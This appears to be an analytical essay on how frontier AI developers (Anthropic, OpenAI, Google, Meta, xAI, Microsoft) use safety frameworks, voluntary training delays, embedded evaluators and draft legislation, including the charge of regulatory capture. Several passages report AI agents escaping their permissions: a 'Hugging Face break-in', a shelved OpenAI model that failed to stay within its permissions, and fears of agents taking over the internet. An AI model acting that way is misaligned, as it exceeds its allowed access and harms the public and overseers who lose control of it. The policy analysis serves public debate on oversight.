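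Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. This comes closer to what safety frameworks promise, because OpenAI acted on a test result before releasing the model. But it did so after two months of bad publicity, when another escape would have been especially harmful to the company, so it is hard to know whether it would have made the same decision in the spring.

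In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down, alongside AI's growing role in building its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.

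On 30 November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced a six-week training delay and a 14-day waiting period. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the company's latest steps as voluntary and said it hoped to formalise them over time. A voluntary delay can be just as useful as a promised one, but rivals and the public can't rely on the company to delay again.

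Google, Meta and xAI took fewer publicly visible steps. 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, less than a month after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI's difficulties didn't stop its competitors from releasing new models, though the timing of xAI's release doesn't show that Grok was unsafe.

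All three companies signed the Joint Commitment in September, but none appears to have announced a training pause comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### What rivals were willing to match

Rivals matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators more readily than they matched any delay. Sam Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", but the post did not commit xAI to anything. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had reached its access agreement with four outside organisations.

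According to thezvi, who welcomed the original pledges, neither company has fully kept them. He writes that the evaluators have useful access but less than an employee would, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. That concern is understandable, but the companies pledged access like an employee's, and companies already trust employees with commercial secrets.

Amodei believes that competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. In the game above, this would raise the payoff for holding back. It could also explain why OpenAI matched the evaluator pledge so quickly. But Amodei relies on his own experience rather than data, and thezvi points out that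 candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

Recruits and good publicity are more likely to outweigh the drawbacks of admitting a few evaluators than those of delaying a major model. Amodei accepts that larger steps need coordination, some of which would need government support. Even so, embedded evaluators could make a joint slowdown easier, because each developer would have better evidence that the others were keeping their promises.

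The developers have not agreed on a joint slowdown. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first with a full pause, and they had not said what would trigger one, what would end it, or who would decide.

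## What a developer gains and risks by acting ahead of the law

A developer that takes costly precautions before the law requires them bears the expense alone as long as its rivals do less. It also has to decide whether to offer its framework as a model for legislation. If it does, rivals can accuse it of writing the rules to suit itself, but if it presents the framework only as its own policy, it can't claim that the framework protects the public from other developers' models.

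A simple calculation shows how little one careful company can achieve. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

- if nobody changes anything: 1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%
- if one developer eliminates its own risk: 1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%
- if a law halves every developer's risk: 1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

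With these invented figures, a half-effective rule for every company protects the public better than perfect behaviour by one. The gap is wider if criminals the careful company turns away can use a rival's model. A developer that believes its own warnings therefore has a good reason to lobby for a law, but so does one that wants to burden its competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

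### Who rewards a careful developer

Regulators can reward an early mover by adopting its practices, which spares it the expense of changing them later. California made it mandatory to publish a framework, which Anthropic already did, and the EU's Code judges developers by the methods most of them accept. However, The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* notes that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The Pentagon ban followed a dispute over military uses of Claude, not over Anthropic's safety framework. Still, neither episode suggests that a reputation for caution earns a developer federal goodwill.

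There is less evidence about customers. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, advises companies that depend on advanced AI to discuss safety testing, incident reporting and security with their suppliers, because these will probably shape future contracts. A developer that already has such procedures would find those conversations easier. But customers dislike safeguards that interrupt legitimate work, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might do this.

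Investors may care more about a developer's commercial plans than about its voluntary restraint. Amodei's November essay was about slowing down, but it moved the share prices of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Traders were reacting to his mention that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares that month, and public shareholders may be less patient with a voluntary delay than its founders are.

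Recruits seem to reward caution most directly, judging by Amodei's account of what candidates tell the companies they turn down. Rivals mostly benefit when a careful developer delays. They have reason to copy its practices only if these are easy to adopt, or if recruits, customers or governments begin to expect them.

### What the developers ask legislators to require

Anthropic has made four proposals in less than two years. In July 2025 it asked for a transparency law covering the largest developers, and suggested a cutoff of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. These developers would have to publish a safety framework and summaries of their tests, and lying about compliance would be illegal. The law would not give anyone the power to block a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained that laws written before the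 risks were clear might have created pointless duties and missed the real dangers. That is plausible, but Anthropic would also have had little to change, because it already published most of what the law would require.

In the same essay, he argued that the risks had arrived and that governments should regulate frontier models much as they regulate aircraft, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework. The proposed rules would cover a developer that trained models with more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. The developer would test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could make those dangers worse. At least one independent evaluator would then publish a review of the developer's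 risk report and say whether it disagreed with the conclusions.

Anthropic offered several options for blocking. An agency could act if a developer skipped its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Legislators could let the agency impose remedies itself or require it to go to court. Anthropic also said Congress should override state law only narrowly, and only if the federal regime matched or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework.

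The draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was narrower. As described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would require the Commerce Department to go to federal court to block a model. The danger would have to be imminent, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Disclosure and incident reporting are the core of the California law Anthropic had supported a year earlier.

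Amodei's five principles of 30 November moved back towards the June position and in places went further. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally and before they release it. Authorities could halt training, internal use or release. Companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. After a large jump in ability, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

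The other large developers have been less specific. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies. OpenAI wants the government to build up CAISI as its central testing body but doesn't say whether CAISI should be able to stop a release. OpenAI also proposes "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that lead to a national standard. Each state law would require a public framework, incident reports and independent audits, while the federal government would handle national security and highly technical reviews.

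Google proposes an industry-funded body under government supervision, the Federal AI Regulation Organization. Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, a developer would certify to this body that it had met the requirements. Established audit firms would visit once a year and initially check whether the developer had followed its own process.

Microsoft asked for much more in a May 2023 blueprint, which called for a new regulator to license highly capable models before deployment, license the data centres that train them and receive advance notice of large training runs. Pielemeier and colleagues still treat the blueprint as Microsoft's position, so the company doesn't appear to have replaced it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has since criticised the current patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

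Meta rejects review before release. Mark Zuckerberg argues that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. He would instead give the government technical staff and models that are still being trained. Officials could then see a danger earlier than they would by testing at release, but they would have no power to act on it.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests | Who can block a release | State law |
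|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | The largest developers | The developer | Nobody | No condition on it |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers above set levels of computation and AI revenue or research spending | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Overridden narrowly, and only by a strong federal law |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The largest developers | The developer and registered evaluators | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
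| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Developers at or near the frontier | A government agency or authorised third parties, plus embedded evaluators | The authorities, who could also halt training | States free to go further in most areas |
| OpenAI | Frontier developers | CAISI and independent auditors | Not addressed | States lead towards a national standard |
| Google | Developers of significantly more capable models | The developer, with yearly audits | Nobody at their own discretion | No explicit position |
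| Microsoft, 2023 | Developers of highly capable models and the data centres that train them | Outside testers, as part of licensing | The licensing body | Critical of the patchwork |
| Meta | Frontier developers | The government, during training | Nobody | Focuses on cooperation with Washington |

Several companies have proposed legal requirements stricter than their own policies. OpenAI wants every state to require independent audits, but its Preparedness Framework leaves most outside testing to the company's discretion. Google proposes yearly audits, but its framework treats outside review as optional. Microsoft proposed licences but has not firmly committed to an outside audit. Anthropic wants independent evaluators to review every large developer regularly, but its own policy requires a full outside review only in narrow circumstances.

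The waiting period is easiest to quantify because Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own models and asking legislators for 60 to 90. If each generation of models takes 180 days to build and depends on help from the one before, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 8%, and a 60- to 90-day wait lengthens it by a third to a half. If AI cut the building time to almost nothing, a 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. Developers could weaken either limit by continuing research with older models during the wait.

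The difference between 14 and 90 days would fit a company that fears losing ground if it acts alone, but also one that knows a proposal places no burden on it until it becomes law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic's own delay could grow over time, and outsiders will be able to check whether it does.

### The charge of regulatory capture

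David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he thought was harming start-ups. A month later, after Anthropic reported a largely automated cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge. He wrote that people seeking regulatory capture were using dubious studies to get open models, whose weights anyone can download, "regulated out of existence".

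Cohere has also pushed back, in a post about who gets to define the rules for AI. Unlike a start-up with no framework, Cohere has one, but it puts less weight on catastrophes than most do. A law built around catastrophes would therefore resemble its larger rivals' frameworks much more than Cohere's.

Amodei replied to Sacks that California's law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by harming them. In his September 2026 essay, he listed accusations of regulatory capture among the downsides Anthropic accepts for supporting regulation. Amodei is an interested party, but anyone can check the exemption.

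#### Whom the thresholds exempt

The size limits mostly contradict Sacks. Anthropic's June proposal would cover Anthropic and its main rivals but exempt start-ups, universities and nearly everyone who builds on another company's model. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic also raised its suggested revenue cutoff from about $100 million to $500 million, which exempts more companies.

The thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal differ from California's in ways that don't obviously favour Anthropic. A laboratory that has no sales and spends $2 billion a year on research would be exempt from California's duty to write a framework, but the proposal would cover it. A conglomerate with $200 billion in revenue, only $300 million of it from AI, and $800 million in AI research spending could be covered in California but exempt under the proposal.

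Thresholds that exempt start-ups do less to answer LeCun's point about open models. A large developer of open models can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them, so it couldn't comply with an order to restrict a model already in use. Regulators might therefore demand far more evidence before an open release. Exempt start-ups that lost access to open models would have to buy more from companies like Anthropic, which would help Anthropic commercially. Demanding more evidence could also be right, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. A fair law would have to weigh that danger against the benefits of open release.

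#### Whether the rule costs its author less

Anthropic already publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its June proposal would require one every six months. Anthropic would therefore have to change little, while a rival without such reports would have to start from scratch. If full compliance cost $20 million a year and Anthropic already spent $15 million of that voluntarily, the law would add $5 million to Anthropic's annual costs and $20 million to an unprepared rival's.

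The burden also depends on a developer's revenue, since $20 million is 4% of $500 million but 0.04% of $50 billion. It would be heaviest for companies just above the threshold, which are the most likely to be growing into serious competitors.

These figures can't prove capture, because any developer that adopts a good practice early will find it cheaper than its rivals do to comply with a law requiring it. A proposal that would hurt the company making it is more informative. The 60-to-90-day wait is an example, because it would fall hardest on whichever company has the best model and relies on it most to build the next. Anthropic says Claude already leads a quarter of its research work.

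Anthropic's position on lawsuits is also evidence against regulatory capture. A company writing rules in its own favour would want compliance to protect it in court, as certification under California's SB 813 would help to do. Anthropic's June framework rules out any such immunity or presumption. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying in November that companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have followed AI legislation.

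#### Who would supply the evaluators

Mandatory evaluation creates a market for evaluators, but few organisations can do the work. METR, which Anthropic credits with the idea behind its safety policy, now has an access agreement with OpenAI. An outside evaluator may be honest and still depend on good relations with the few companies it assesses.

Anthropic's June framework suggested licensing evaluators, paying them from a common fund, rating their work and assigning them to developers at random. Pielemeier and colleagues found that no other company had gone into as much detail about evaluators' independence. The October draft left out most of these proposals. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and evaluators could certify themselves.

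Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Google's choice of established audit firms would bring in companies with other sources of income, but those firms know more about checking procedures than about judging whether a model could help design a pathogen.

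Government testers would avoid most of these conflicts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessments could be faster than building a private testing industry. The institute was commenting on a plan for compulsory testing by CAISI. Under that plan, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The strength of such a rule depends on CAISI's staffing. OpenAI's proposal to expand CAISI would have the same weakness if the law didn't give CAISI the power to stop releases.

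Sacks's accusation does not account for the fact that a company can also shape regulation to suit itself by spending money to prevent it. In October, for example, the journalist Teddy Schleifer reported that Meta had put $65 million into campaigning over AI in the midterm elections and then withdrawn $25 million.

### The complaint that the proposals are too weak

Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's October draft as too weak compared with the FRONTIER Act, which would license verifiers and let officials make detailed rules. The draft had no licensing and allowed almost no rulemaking, so once it overrode the state laws, only Congress could make the standards stricter.

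Blocking a model would also be hard. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so he thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to restrict than they are now.

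Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) went too far in concluding that the government would be unable to regulate a model that might kill only a few people. The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage applied to emergency orders and left liability and other laws in place. But the Hugging Face break-in did not reach either figure, so to act on a similar incident, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was imminent.

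thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces the reply of Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the June framework that left out newer ideas, and said the threshold came from California law. He promised to rewrite the section on state law so that states could, for example, set standards for evaluators. He also pointed to additions made after the summer's incidents: a court could halt internal use of a model, and developers would have to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems.

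Those additions are valuable, and Bullock initially called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had offered. But Cimino's description of the draft as a translation is hard to accept. The June framework said Congress should leave state law alone unless the federal regime at least matched the framework's strongest measures. The draft dropped or weakened several of those measures and still overrode state law. Cimino also said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent developers from shopping for lenient evaluators, although the company had published several answers in June.

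In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi gives a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic feared the government more than it feared unsafe rivals. Bullock observed that the most weakened provisions, on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, were also the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. The events of February and June gave Anthropic grounds for that fear. However, a bill that protects developers from an arbitrary president would look much like one that protects them from proper oversight, and this draft did both.

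By the end of November, Bullock was much harsher. In remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he praised Amodei's essay but said that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which did none of the sensible things the essay described. He proposed that someone write the strong bill Amodei had outlined, so that Anthropic would have to say publicly whether it supported the bill. Amodei has said that passing such a law will be one of his top priorities. Anthropic has the means to try, since Mother Jones reports that it spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

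Other critics think even the November principles fall short. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that nothing in them would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can yet reliably judge a new model's dangers, so official approval might let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They call this regulatory capture. Sacks uses the same term to accuse Anthropic of using rules to keep others out, but Westover and Sheffield fear rules so easy to satisfy that every large developer benefits. The October draft supports their concern much better than his accusation.

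### Regulating oneself to forestall the law

The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett explained in 2000 why companies might restrain themselves even if nobody rewards them for it. In their model, companies first decide how much to reduce pollution voluntarily. The public then decides whether to spend time and money organising and lobbying for a law. If companies cut enough pollution at the start, a law would add too little to be worth the campaign.

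Suppose a law would give the public benefits worth 30, and campaigning for it would cost them 10. If companies do nothing voluntarily, people campaign and gain a net 20. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 21, the law would add only 9, which is less than the cost of campaigning, so nobody campaigns. Both sides are better off, because the public gains 21 instead of 20 and the companies avoid a stricter rule, but the public gets less protection than the law would have provided.

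Suppose a frightening accident makes the law worth 50 and reduces the cost of campaigning to 4, because the issue already has people's attention. Companies would have to provide more than 46 to prevent a campaign, and they may decide that this costs more than the law would.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested whether the threat of regulation led companies in the United States to cut toxic emissions, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat. Companies reduced their emissions more where the threat was greater. King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, improved no faster than other chemical companies. The two findings are compatible, because a threat of regulation can make a whole industry improve even if the industry's own programme is ineffective.

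Some of the history of AI frameworks fits the theory. Companies made their first promises in 2023, when governments were considering rules. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 and cited the federal shift towards competitiveness as one reason. After the July break-in, when calls for legislation grew, developers slowed down and let in outside evaluators. But the break-in was also direct evidence of danger, so they might have done the same even if no law had seemed likely.

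The theory depends most on the assumptions that fit AI worst, namely that the public can see what voluntary measures are worth and can rely on them to last. Outsiders struggle to measure how much danger a safeguard removes, and AI developers can rewrite their frameworks after a campaign has lost momentum. A company could therefore offer benefits that appear to be worth 21, wait for attention to fade and deliver benefits worth 5.

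Anthropic's main public strategy is also the opposite of the one in the model, since it says it wants a law. But a company can prevent a strict law by helping to pass a mild one. thezvi suspected the October draft was meant to do this, because critics expected the next Congress to favour tougher rules. If the draft had passed unrevised, states could not have filled its gaps, and advocates would have had to start again in Congress. Anthropic's promise to revise it and the November principles are evidence against that motive, but the bill Anthropic eventually supports will be better evidence.

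### Whether there is a race to the top

Amodei argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible and making rivals want to match them. In his November essay, he acknowledges that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. His argument therefore holds only if rivals improve their practices enough to offset the acceleration.

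The dates on which companies published safety frameworks provide a rough test.

| When | Who published a framework | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | The White House had obtained voluntary commitments in July |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, as a trial version | Britain had asked for companies' safety policies that autumn |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | The Seoul summit began four days later |
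| Summer 2024 | Magic and Naver | The Seoul pledge had set a deadline |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI | The Seoul deadline fell that month |

OpenAI's framework is the strongest evidence that Anthropic influenced other developers, because it followed within three months and built on the same idea. But Britain had put the question to both companies, which may also explain the timing. The deadline is a better explanation for most of the other frameworks, since six companies published in the month it fell, almost a year and a half after Anthropic.

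Anthropic may have influenced its rivals indirectly. The Seoul pledge asked for much the same things as Anthropic's policy and METR's proposal. By showing that a company could write a safety framework, Anthropic made it easier for governments to ask for one. This would be a real contribution, but most of the pressure on rivals would still have come from governments, and rivals' frameworks often had little substance.

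Embedded evaluators are a clearer example. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge almost at once, before the White House accord asked every signatory for an outside auditor. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny over the Hugging Face break-in, so it faced pressure from more than recruits and rivals. But competition has also led all four of the largest developers to weaken or abandon their promises to pause.

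Amodei also wrote in June that Anthropic's peers had been moving towards positions it had advocated for years. OpenAI's support for audits and Google's proposed standards body fit that description, but Meta's rejection of review before release does not. Other companies also called for a power to block models before Anthropic did. In May 2023, Microsoft asked for licences and Sam Altman told the Senate that an agency should license the most capable models. Anthropic's 2025 proposal did not include a power to block models, and by the time Anthropic asked for one in 2026, OpenAI's agenda no longer addressed whether anyone should have it.
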